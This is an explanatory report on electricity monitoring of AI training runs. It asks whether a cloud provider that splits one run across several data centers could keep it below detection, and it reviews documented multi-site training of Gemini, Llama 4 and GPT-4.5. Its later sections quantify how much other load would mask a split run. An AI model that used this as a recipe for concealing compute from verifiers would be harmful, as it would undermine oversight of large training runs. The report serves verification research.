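# Training one AI model across several of a cloud provider's data centers: would it hide the run from electricity monitoring?

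## Why electricity is watched, and what splitting a run would change

Electricity monitoring is a proposed way to check, from outside a data center, whether the computers inside are training a large AI model. The idea comes from research on AI governance, usually as a way to verify compliance with an agreement, between states or between a regulator and a company, that limits the largest training runs or requires notice of them. A large run needs many chips, which draw power for as long as they work, and an inspector can meter a supply cable without seeing the model, the code or the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of possible checks, lists power draw among the measurements that may let an inspector tell AI development from deployment.

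According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most such schemes assume that the most advanced models are trained in centralised, identifiable data centers with large clusters of chips. A cloud provider, which rents out computing from its own data centers, could divide one run among several of them. Each site's meter would then record only part of the load.

### What a training run is

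In a training run, chips produce a model by repeatedly adjusting a long list of numbers, the model's parameters, as they process a large body of data. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would need more than 10,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, while 50,000 such chips working together without pause would finish in about eleven weeks. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern of thousands of chips running at or near full power for several days to several months, and gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

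The chips train the model in steps. Each adjustment to the model builds on the one before, so the chips have to combine their results throughout training, not only at the end. In each training step, every chip processes its part of a batch of data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine these results (the synchronisation), update the model, and start on the next batch. In synchronous training, no chip starts the next step early, so each step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes.

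This routine makes power use rise and fall, because chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this regular rise and fall, the cadence, as repeating about once a second.

Published descriptions of these power swings vary. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on large H100 jobs in which the swings repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, puts the drop at 80–95% of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second, whereas simulations by Kimpson and colleagues assume a dip of around 30%. One group describes the exchange as a brief spike in power rather than a dip. For a monitor, the direction matters less than the repetition, but the depth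 matters a lot because a shallow dip is harder to distinguish from changes in a site's other loads.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured here in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is power added up over time, so drawing one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). The research organisation Epoch AI, working with the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, found that the largest training runs exceeded 100 MW and that many runs lasted more than 100 days. A run that drew 100 MW for 100 days, at 24 hours a day, would use 240,000 MWh.

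The distinction matters because a total doesn't show when the energy was used. Averaged over a year, those 240,000 MWh come to 27 MW, so an inspector who had only the annual figure could not tell the run from a steady, office-like load of 27 MW. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that energy puts only a loose limit on how much computing a site can have done, because the energy that one operation uses depends on how the chip carries it out.

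A meter at the grid connection also measures more than the chips' power use. Cooling and electrical losses take about 9–17% of a site's energy at the efficiencies Mughees and colleagues assume, so a site with 100 MW of computing equipment draws 110 to 120 MW from the grid. Batteries and backup supplies between the chips and the grid can also reduce fast swings in power use before they reach the meter.

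### Who can meter a site

The operator has by far the most detailed view, because its chips report their own power draw and its scheduling software records which job runs where. But a monitor who relies on those records has to trust the operator. An operator could spoof the on-chip readings or replay old ones, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

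The utility that sells the electricity also has a meter, for billing. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), it records cumulative use at low time resolution and does not show which devices draw the power or why. For a century, grid companies did not need to know what any one customer was doing, because the demands of millions of small, unrelated customers add up to a smooth and predictable total.

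Grid operators, who balance supply and demand on the high-voltage network, take readings much more often. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that they hold one-second power readings from their substations, but that their standard alarms compare each substation only with its own limit, never with its neighbours. One-second readings are also too slow to capture fast swings in power. Following a cycle takes more than two readings per cycle, so these readings clearly show a swing that repeats every ten seconds but not one that repeats every second.

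Grid bodies have begun to ask for more than this, for reliability rather than AI oversight. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, advises planners to collect information on what each large computing site is for. This may include percentages for AI training, inference (running a finished model for its users) and other work. The alert also advises owners of transmission lines to install fast recorders at such sites, but both recommendations are voluntary.

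Public statistics are further behind. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national use with a model built on equipment shipments, not from site meters. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration launched voluntary pilot surveys, for which it identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). In November it proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, according to *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026). Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to a Chinese-language news report, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). The same report describes a federal decision that utilities must enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. These measures would help a monitor list the big sites, but an annual total would not show whether a run had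 taken place or when it began.

The remaining option is for the monitor to install its own meter. Kimpson and colleagues describe a passive, tamper-protected device that clamps around an input cable and takes around ten readings a second. It can follow a one-second cycle, and the monitor doesn't have to trust the operator's staff or chips. However, it produces only a single series of readings for the whole site or for one rack (a cabinet of servers), without identifying which job drew the power.

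### Three signals at the meter

The simplest measurement in such a record is the load, the number of megawatts the site draws. Bashir and colleagues put traditional cloud data centers at up to 100 MW, inference sites at hundreds of megawatts, and training sites at hundreds of megawatts to 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW). A high load therefore shows that a site could hold a large run, but not that it does. The pattern of load over a day or a week adds a little evidence, because inference load rises and falls with user demand, while training load is steadier when measured hour by hour.

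A lasting change in a site's load is another kind of evidence. When a run starts on idle chips, the load rises by the run's power and stays up until the run ends, perhaps months later. A monitor can look for this rise even at a site whose usual load is unremarkable. But the rise has to stand out from ordinary variation, and it could have another cause, such as a new building or a big new customer. If the run instead takes over chips from other work, the load changes only by the difference in power between the two.

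The cadence is the most specific of the three. Ordinary cloud sites run tens or hundreds of millions of tiny jobs that start at different times, so the site's total power draw drifts over minutes or hours, as *EasyRider* describes. A large synchronous run instead makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall rhythmically, because its chips calculate and wait in unison. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), the swings of individual chips add up to large swings for the whole data center when a considerable majority of the chips serve a single job.

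### What division does to each signal

If a provider divides a run that draws P megawatts equally among N sites, the run adds P/N megawatts to each site's load. For example, a 100 MW run makes up 40% of the load at a site that draws 250 MW in total. Divided among four such sites, it draws 25 MW at each, or 10% of the load. The level of power draw at any one site is then weaker evidence of a run, and the lasting change in load is a quarter of what it would have been. But if all the parts start and stop together, these smaller changes happen on the same dates at every site.

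The effect of splitting a run on the cadence of its power swings depends on how the sites cooperate. In synchronous training, every site exchanges results with the others at every step, so the swings have the same period everywhere. Each site's swing is only a fraction of the original, but Chaudhary and colleagues expect power at every participating campus to rise and fall at nearly the same time.

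In low-communication training, each site takes many steps between exchanges with the other sites. The chips within a site still have to combine their results at every step, so each site still has a cadence, but the sites no longer need to stay in step with each other. Exchanges between sites are rare. For INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, they were 38 minutes apart, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

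Splitting a run across N sites does not change its total power, so a monitor who adds the readings from all the sites recovers the full P, along with the ordinary variation of every site. If those variations are independent and each has a typical size σ, their total grows only as the square root of N, because some sites happen to be up while others are down. The ratio of the run's power to the variation is then P/(σ√N), compared with P/(Nσ) at any single site and P/σ if the provider had not split the run. With four sites, the run is twice as prominent in the sum as at one site, and half as prominent as it would have been undivided. Adding the readings helps only a monitor who knows which sites to include, and the variations may not be independent, since the same customers can make several sites busy at once.

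### The question, and why providers split runs

The question is whether a monitor who can meter each of a large cloud provider's known sites would recognise one training run that the provider has divided among several of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding the world's AI chips and checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run as separate goals. Only the second is at issue here, so secret data centers are outside the scope.

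Recognizing a split run from its electricity use is still hard, because a big provider's sites are full of other work, some of it also training. Epoch AI estimates that AI power use is divided roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, so a faint rhythm in one site's power use could easily come from a small, ordinary job. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying chips' work from measurements like power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code. They also worried that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, in which case even fairly small data centers would need watching. They were considering a government that cheats on a treaty. A cloud provider under a regulator is easier to deal with, if only because the regulator can ask it to account for what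 its sites are doing.

Providers have an ordinary reason to split a run, since one site may not have enough power or space. Epoch AI found that the power demand of the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and forecast that it would reach 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. Training across several sites may let a run use more power than any one site can supply, and Google DeepMind has already trained models this way. Mughees and colleagues note that even a region with plenty of electricity may have little secure capacity left at the point where a large campus would connect.

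No public source reports a cloud provider splitting a run to hide it. The literature does discuss the possibility, calling it "compute structuring" by analogy with breaking up bank deposits so that each stays below a reporting limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a version in which a malicious customer spreads the work over several cloud companies, none of which can see the whole run unless they share information. A provider that splits a run among its own sites, by contrast, has the records for every part.

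## Which models have been trained across several data centers

Google and Meta have each described training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in more than one data center, and OpenAI has described training one across multiple clusters. Other companies have announced networks that could support such a run. These reports are hard to compare because companies use the same terms differently. A "data center" can be one building or a whole campus, and a "cluster" is a set of chips on one network, regardless of where the chips are located.

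### How to judge a report of multi-site training

The distance between data centers matters to a monitor mainly because it determines how many meters record the run and who holds the readings. If buildings on one campus share a grid connection, dividing a run among them still raises the load at the shared meter by the run's full power. Sites in one region, tens of kilometers apart, have separate meters, but the same utility or grid operator may well serve them all. Sites in distant regions probably have different utilities, and possibly different regulators, so perhaps nobody already holds all the readings.

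The evidence for these runs varies in strength. Technical reports by the people who ran the training are the best source. They usually explain how the chips divided the work but tend to be vague about where the chips were. Company statements, such as an executive's remark or a blog post, can confirm that a run took place but seldom give enough detail to check. Outside analysts use satellite images, permits and filings. They can often supply the distances that companies leave out, but they can't tell from a photograph which job a building's chips are running. The evidence is weakest when a company says that its network can join several sites but doesn't name a model that it trained across them.

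A report that a developer trained at several sites may also not describe a single run. A developer with chips at five sites may be running five separate jobs. Training also now has several stages. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which it learns from scored attempts) and the generation of synthetic data. A developer that pre-trained a model in one state and fine-tuned it in another could truthfully say that it had used two sites, even if it never divided a run between them.

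### Google's Gemini models

The earliest well-documented case is Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models that Google announced in December 2023. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the company trained Ultra on a large fleet of Google-designed TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. It organised the chips into SuperPods of 4,096 each. Google divided the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism across SuperPods, so that each SuperPod worked on its own share of the data between synchronisations. Google wrote that the network between the data centers was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

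That report alone doesn't show whether the "data centers" were neighboring buildings. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He would not say how many locations there were. He gave two reasons for using several. If one location has a power problem, the others provide some resilience, and together they have space and power for a larger cluster than one would. Kurian's "sites" may not each have had a separate grid connection, but a place that holds several clusters sounds more like a campus than a building.

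Google trained its next well-documented model in a similar way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, spread over multiple data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) repeats this and reports that the run's goodput, the rate of useful progress after losses to errors and failures, was 93%. Gemini 1.0, trained at a smaller scale, had a goodput of 97%. Larger runs also suffer more hardware failures, so the difference doesn't show how much progress was lost to the distance between data centers.

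Those failures might also help a monitor recognize a run spread across several sites. Hardware faults interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Each time, Google's software dropped the failed group of chips and continued with the rest, losing tens of seconds of training. In a synchronous run, a pause like that would presumably stop work at every site at once. Meters at all the sites might then record the same short dips in power at the same irregular moments, a pattern that separate jobs would be unlikely to produce.

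Google's descriptions of these runs don't give the distances between the data centers. The best outside estimate is from *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It identified two main regions where Google had several large AI sites, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In the Iowa and Nebraska region, three sites around Omaha were about 15 miles (24 km) apart, and a fourth was about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. The paper also reported that Google's software could divide a synchronous run among several campuses in a region.

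If that analysis is right, the Gemini sites were probably tens of kilometers apart. But the analysis doesn't link either Gemini run to those campuses, and it appeared ten months before the Gemini 2.5 report. The training method is consistent with short distances, since every step has to wait for the slowest exchange, but it doesn't prove that the sites were close together.

Less is public about later models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Google trained the model on TPUs, describes pods in general terms and notes that training can be spread over many TPU devices. All of this would also be true of a run in one building. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls such cards "simple, structured overviews" in its *Model cards* index, which includes an October 2026 entry for Gemini 4 Argon. A monitor would do better to ask Google where it trained its newest models.

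Google has announced much more capacity than these runs used. Google Cloud said in 2026 that it could connect 134,000 of its newest training chips into one training cluster in a single data center, and more than one million across several sites. This is a claim about what the network can do, so it doesn't count as another example of a run split across data centers.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta has given the most detailed account of moving from training in one building to training in several. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings.

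Meta's engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanging the most data were closest together. Groups of chips in constant communication stayed within one zone of a building. Between zones, Meta used pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold successive layers of the model and pass their results along. Between buildings, it used data parallelism, as Google did, because much of that exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating.

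Li and colleagues describe buildings in the same region as tens of kilometers to 100 km apart, and they put the links in this deployment at the lower end of that range. Their measurements imply that the buildings can't have been much more than 18 km apart along the cable. The delay was at most 85 microseconds for 99% of the traffic between buildings, and light in optical fiber covers about 208,000 km a second (the speed Patel and colleagues use), or about 18 km in that time. The buildings may have been a good deal closer, since switches also add delay.

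Eighteen kilometers is consistent with either separate sites in one region or buildings on a single large campus. Llama 4 is therefore solid evidence that a developer can train a frontier model across buildings, but weaker evidence that the training drew power through more than one grid connection.

Meta is preparing to train models across distant regions. Li and colleagues write that limits on energy and grid capacity are forcing the company to expand to regions that may be more than 200 km apart. To prepare, they connected clusters of H100 chips through spools holding up to 500 km of fiber, which reproduce the delay of a long route. They considered only ways of reducing traffic that leave the result of training unchanged, to avoid complicating the work of the teams developing the models. If Meta keeps to that rule, its sites will still exchange results at every training step, even when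 they are far apart.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has the clearest example of a link between distant regions. In November 2025, it announced that it had connected the first two of its large Fairwater AI data centers, the first in Wisconsin and the second in Atlanta, which had begun operating that October. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Light in fiber takes at least 5.4 milliseconds to travel that distance one way, more than sixty times the delay between Meta's buildings.

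The sites communicate over the AI Wide Area Network, a dedicated network whose fiber doesn't carry ordinary cloud traffic. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (2025), the company built some of the cables for it and repurposed others it had acquired years before. It had deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber and increased its total fiber mileage by more than a quarter in a year.

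Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, said the purpose was to have a network of sites support one job. Microsoft said it built the second site so far from the first because land and power were available there. Kurian gave the same reason for Google, but Microsoft's sites are much farther apart.

Microsoft's technical account of the launch, *Infinite scale*, emphasizes flexibility more. In it, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, writes that the network lets the company allocate many kinds of AI work among its sites and keep its chips busy. Microsoft could do both without ever splitting one training run between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

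Neither of those accounts names a model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, said at the time that developers would need to train across several regions, but that nobody had "really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. He seems to be describing what the network was for, rather than a run that had already taken place. The Wisconsin site, at one end of the link, officially started operating only in June 2026, according to the Russian-language news report *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (ServerNews, 2026). Parts of it may have been in use before that, but a full-scale run across both sites in 2025 seems unlikely.

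Evidence from outside Microsoft doesn't establish whether any model has been trained across several of Microsoft's data centers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a likely user of the Wisconsin site, but that is an inference about the customer, not about a training run. OpenAI says in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) that it uses a new network protocol called MRC in the Fairwater supercomputers and at a site in Abilene, Texas, and has trained multiple models with it.

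A company can use the same protocol, or set of rules for moving data, separately in each location, so its use in both places doesn't show that a run spanned them. The accompanying paper, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), describes a pre-training job on 50,000 GPUs in one cluster and another on 75,000 GPUs. It mentions forwarding data between clusters only in passing.

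So there is no public confirmation, as of December 2026, that anyone has trained a named model across both Fairwater sites.

### OpenAI's move to several clusters and back to one site

OpenAI has confirmed that it divided the training of GPT-4.5 among several clusters, but it has not confirmed where they were. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in a recorded conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated transcripts, that the company had to do this because the model needed more computing than was available "as part of one cluster".

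This is good evidence for a company statement, because it comes from someone responsible for the system and concerns one named model. But Tootoonchian's remarks don't specify where the clusters were or how often they exchanged results. Kurian's remark about Gemini shows that a single site can hold several clusters, so the GPT-4.5 run could have taken place on one campus or in several states. A monitor therefore can't infer from the word "multicluster" that more than one meter recorded the load.

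According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* (2026), the company later trained a newer model, GPT-5.5, at a single site, Stargate in Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's computing equipment at 824 MW as of November 2026, with computing capacity equal to about one million H100 chips. Both figures date from after GPT-5.5 was trained, so they don't show how much of the site that run used.

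The sequence suggests that developers do not move steadily from one site to many. OpenAI used several clusters when no single one was large enough, and it could return to one site once it had a big enough one. A monitor could therefore reasonably ask why a provider split a run when a big enough site was available. The provider might have a good explanation, such as other customers' bookings.

### Amazon, Anthropic and other providers

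Some projects that appear in the same news stories as Fairwater each occupy a single site. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which GeekWire describes as a similar approach, consists of seven buildings in one complex of more than 1,200 acres. If those buildings share a grid connection, a run that filled all seven would appear at the meter as one large load.

Evidence about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is mostly indirect. In 2024, Patel and colleagues, who are outside the company, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already carrying out plans to expand training from one site to several campuses, but they did not link Anthropic's plans to a specific model. They also listed Claude and xAI's Grok among the models trained synchronously, which does not show whether the training took place at one site or several.

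It is unclear whether Anthropic, xAI or the Chinese providers have trained a model across several data centers. The lack of a well-known case would be poor evidence that a company trains at one site, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Patel and colleagues observed that developers had effectively stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going through hardware failures because the methods had become too valuable to share.

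Smaller companies are also starting to sell clusters that span sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre has connected two data centers 83 km apart and offers them to business customers as one logical cluster. The connection uses 12 strands of dark fiber, which is unlit cable that a network company has already laid and leases to others to light. With a product like this, a customer could run a job across two sites without building a network, and perhaps without thinking much about location. The announcement doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on the cluster.

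### The cases compared

The table includes Llama 3 and GPT-5.5, which their developers trained in one place, for comparison. Dates for models are release years.

| Model | Date | Sites | Distance | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | Several; number undisclosed | Undisclosed; probably one region | Synchronous, data parallelism between SuperPods | Technical report (*Gemini*) and company statement to DCD; distance is outside inference |
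| Llama 3 | 2024 | One building | None | Synchronous | Technical paper by Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Several clusters; locations undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company statement quoted in *GPT 4.5* |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Several buildings | At most about 18 km of cable | Synchronous, data parallelism between buildings | Technical paper by Li and colleagues; distance calculated from delay |
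| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Several data centers; number undisclosed | Undisclosed; probably one region | Synchronous, data parallelism between pods | Technical report (*Gemini 2.5*); distance is outside inference |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | One site, Abilene | None | Undisclosed | Company statement by OpenAI |
| No named model (Fairwater) | Link announced 2025 | Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 1,100 km | Intended for single jobs and for mixed work | Announced capacity, from Microsoft |
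| No named model (Google) | Announced 2026 | Several sites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced capacity, from Google Cloud |
| No named model (WhiteFibre) | Launched 2026 | Two data centers | 83 km | Undisclosed | Announced capacity, from Lagonsin |

None of the models named in the table is confirmed to have been trained across distant regions. The two Gemini runs are the best evidence that a provider can divide a frontier run among sites, but those sites were probably close together. The limit on the distance between buildings is firmest for Llama 4, but those buildings may have shared a grid connection. Where developers have disclosed how they trained a model across sites, the training was synchronous, so in the runs a monitor is most likely to encounter today, power use should fluctuate at the same cadence at every site.

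The Fairwater link shows that Microsoft expects frontier training to spread across regions and has spent heavily to make that possible. Tests and research runs also suggest that training will spread, including NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km and Google DeepMind's work on Decoupled DiLoCo, a form of low-communication training. A monitor should therefore plan for runs that span distant regions, even though no large provider has publicly confirmed one for a named frontier model. Companies disclose little about where they train, so such a run could already have taken place.

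## How much load each site gains, and whether it stands out

On recent chips, a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP draws about 20 MW, and one of 10^27 FLOP draws about 200 MW. Whether a monitor would notice one site's share depends less on the number of sites than on how much other load they carry. It also depends on whether the run adds to that load or replaces it.

### How much power a run draws

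Five quantities determine a run's power. Let C be the run's total FLOP, s the maximum speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, meaning the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. Let T be the duration in seconds and w the power per chip in watts, counting the chip's share of the server, the network and the cooling. Over the whole run each chip completes s × u × T FLOP, so the run needs C / (s × u × T) chips, and its power is

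P = C × w / (s × u × T).

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 5 × 10^28 FLOP training run that takes about 100 days on 10 GW. It assumes about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips with a combined maximum speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30%. The 10 GW works out to about 2,700 W per chip with everything included.

If the chips, utilisation and duration stay the same, power is proportional to total FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the example, draws 20 MW. A run of 10^27 FLOP draws 200 MW, and one of 10^28 FLOP draws 2 GW. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time of writing, used a hundredth of the example's FLOP, which implies about 100 MW. That fits Epoch AI's separate finding that the largest runs exceed 100 MW.

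Figures for an older chip, the H100, provide a check. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW, or 1,050 W per chip, below its maker's rating of 10.2 kW. The researchers' own servers each hold four H100s and draw at most about 3,520 W, or 880 W per chip, excluding minor components. If each H100 sustains 300 trillion operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 38,600 chips. At 880–1,050 W per chip, the servers draw 34–41 MW, or 37–49 MW with cooling and electrical losses.

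This estimate is about twice the figure scaled from Epoch AI's example, mostly because of the number format. A rate of 300 trillion operations a second is about 30% of the H100's maximum with 16-bit numbers, whereas the chip speed in Epoch AI's example corresponds to 8-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the estimate to 19–24 MW. So 20 MW is a fair figure for an efficient run, but a run on older chips or in a less compact number format could draw twice as much. The calculations below use 20 MW because a smaller load is harder for a monitor to detect.

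The power a given run needs will also keep falling. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, so a run that draws 20 MW today would draw about 14 MW on chips a year newer, and so a monitor who looks for a fixed number of megawatts will miss slightly larger runs every year. Stretching the 20 MW run to 200 days would also lower its power, to 10 MW. But the developer would get its model more than three months later, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before because developers want short development cycles.

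### Frontier models may need only 20 MW

A 10^26 FLOP run is larger than the runs behind many current frontier models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

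According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic did the two stages at different times or on different chips, the load at any one moment could be even smaller. Based on the scaling above, a monitor who set an alarm at 100 MW would probably have missed most of the year's Claude models even if Anthropic had trained each one at a single site.

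The statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would draw about 60 MW. Nesov also guessed that one of the smaller Opus models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing. At 1,050 W per chip, that is 26 MW before cooling, again close to the estimate for 10^26 FLOP.

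backslashN thought this was very bad news for agreements that rely on counting computation. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, which may be more than most of these models used. A monitor needs to know which view is right before choosing a threshold, because looking for 20 MW is very different from looking for 200 MW.

### How much a site's load varies anyway

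Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely publish the electricity loads of their sites, which they regard as commercially sensitive. But in 2026 the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba released hourly job records for 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a study from Louisiana State University, uses those records to estimate how much electricity the fleet drew.

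The records contain no meter readings, so Li modeled the power. For each hour, the records show which kinds of job held the chips and how busy the chips were. Li gave each type of chip a rated power and assumed that an idle chip draws 20% of it. In the model, the draw rises from there as the chip gets busier, following a different curve for training, for online inference (answering users as they wait) and for offline inference (working through requests in bulk). Li then added the power drawn by the servers' ordinary processors and multiplied the total by 1.2 to account for cooling and losses.

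In this reconstruction, the fleet drew an average of 55.8 MW. Li repeated the calculation 300 times with different assumptions, and the middle 90% of results ranged from about 46 to 69 MW.

The load was steady from hour to hour. The gap between a day's highest and lowest hours averaged 3.42 MW, or 6.13% of the mean load. Only part of that gap came from a regular daily pattern. Averaged over the whole period, the load was about 3% higher at the busiest hour, in the late afternoon, than at the quietest, in the early morning. The load was steady partly because chips waiting to serve users still draw a lot of power when requests are few, and partly because customers held almost all of the chips almost all of the time.

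Growth changed the load far more than the daily cycle did. The fleet's power draw rose 38.8%, from 46.3 MW in the first week to 64.3 MW in the last, in steps as Alibaba added capacity.

The 6.13% figure describes a whole fleet of clusters, so a single site could easily vary by more. Li found that a cluster's typical variation grew roughly as its mean load to the power 0.662. At that rate, a cluster with a tenth of the fleet's load would vary about 2.2 times as much relative to its size. But Li's range for the exponent is wide, and at the upper end, size would make almost no difference to the percentage variation.

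Alibaba's older fleet used about 360 W per chip, all included, while the newer chips in Epoch AI's example used 2,700 W each. A 100 MW site full of recent chips would hold only about 37,000 of them and would probably run fewer separate jobs, so the start or end of one job would also change the site's total load more.

Load varies much more in a simulated 10 MW facility that hosts many customers' jobs. Vercellino and colleagues built the simulation from the measured power of individual jobs, and *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with it. The standard deviation of the simulated facility's load (the typical distance from the mean) was 30–45% of the mean, depending on how full the facility was. In the model by Chaudhary and colleagues, a single job can occupy up to 256 of the 2,840 servers, or 9% of the site,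 for hours or days.

The contrast with Alibaba is greater than 30% against 6%, because the 30% is a standard deviation and Alibaba's 6.13% is the distance from peak to trough. In a smooth daily wave, that distance is nearly three times the standard deviation, so Alibaba's standard deviation would be only about 2%. A large cloud site probably falls between the two, but neither figure comes from a meter. Chaudhary and colleagues write that their model still has to be checked against readings from the grid connection of a working AI data center. A monitor with its own meter wouldn't have to rely on either figure, since a few months of readings would show how much that site normally varies.

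### Sudden drops at many sites at once

Grid operators do record sudden, large drops in data center load. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported that data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 GW of load on July 22, 2026, the largest such event in the history of the regional grid operator PJM. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, puts the drop at 3 GW and says it took seconds. A similar event in Virginia in 2024 removed 1.5 GW in 82 seconds.

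These drops happened because many data centers switched away from the grid at once to protect their equipment from a disturbance in the supply, not because their computing work changed. The 2026 event followed a routine fault on a transmission line, which the grid's equipment had cleared correctly, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026).

A monitor can usually discount such an event, since the grid operator will have a record of the fault. But several sites can lose load within the same few seconds without sharing a job, so a simultaneous change is good evidence of a split run only after the monitor has ruled out the grid as the cause.

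### When a run fits inside the variation

A run of power P, divided equally among N sites, adds P/N to the load of each. Suppose that each site also draws a load L for its other work, and that this load ordinarily varies by a fraction v. The gain stays within the ordinary variation if P/N is no more than v × L, which is the same as

N × L ≥ P/v.

For a given v, the amount of extra load the sites can absorb depends only on their combined ordinary load. Ten sites of 100 MW can absorb exactly as much as one site of 1 GW. Dividing the run unequally doesn't change the total, since each site can take up to v times its own load. Splitting a run therefore helps conceal it only to the extent that the added sites increase the combined ordinary load.

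For the run to add no more than Alibaba's 6.13% to each site's load, the sites' combined load from other work has to be about 16 times the power of the run. A 200 MW run therefore needs about 3.3 GW of other load, no matter how the provider divides the run among the sites.

| Size of run | Power over 100 days | Combined load needed at v = 6.13% | As sites of 100 MW | As sites of 1 GW | Combined load needed at v = 30% |
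|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 MW | 330 MW | 4 | 1 | 67 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 200 MW | 3.3 GW | 33 | 4 | 670 MW |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2 GW | 33 GW | 327 | 33 | 6.7 GW |

*Author's calculation, using the power per FLOP in Epoch AI's example. Numbers of sites are rounded up.*

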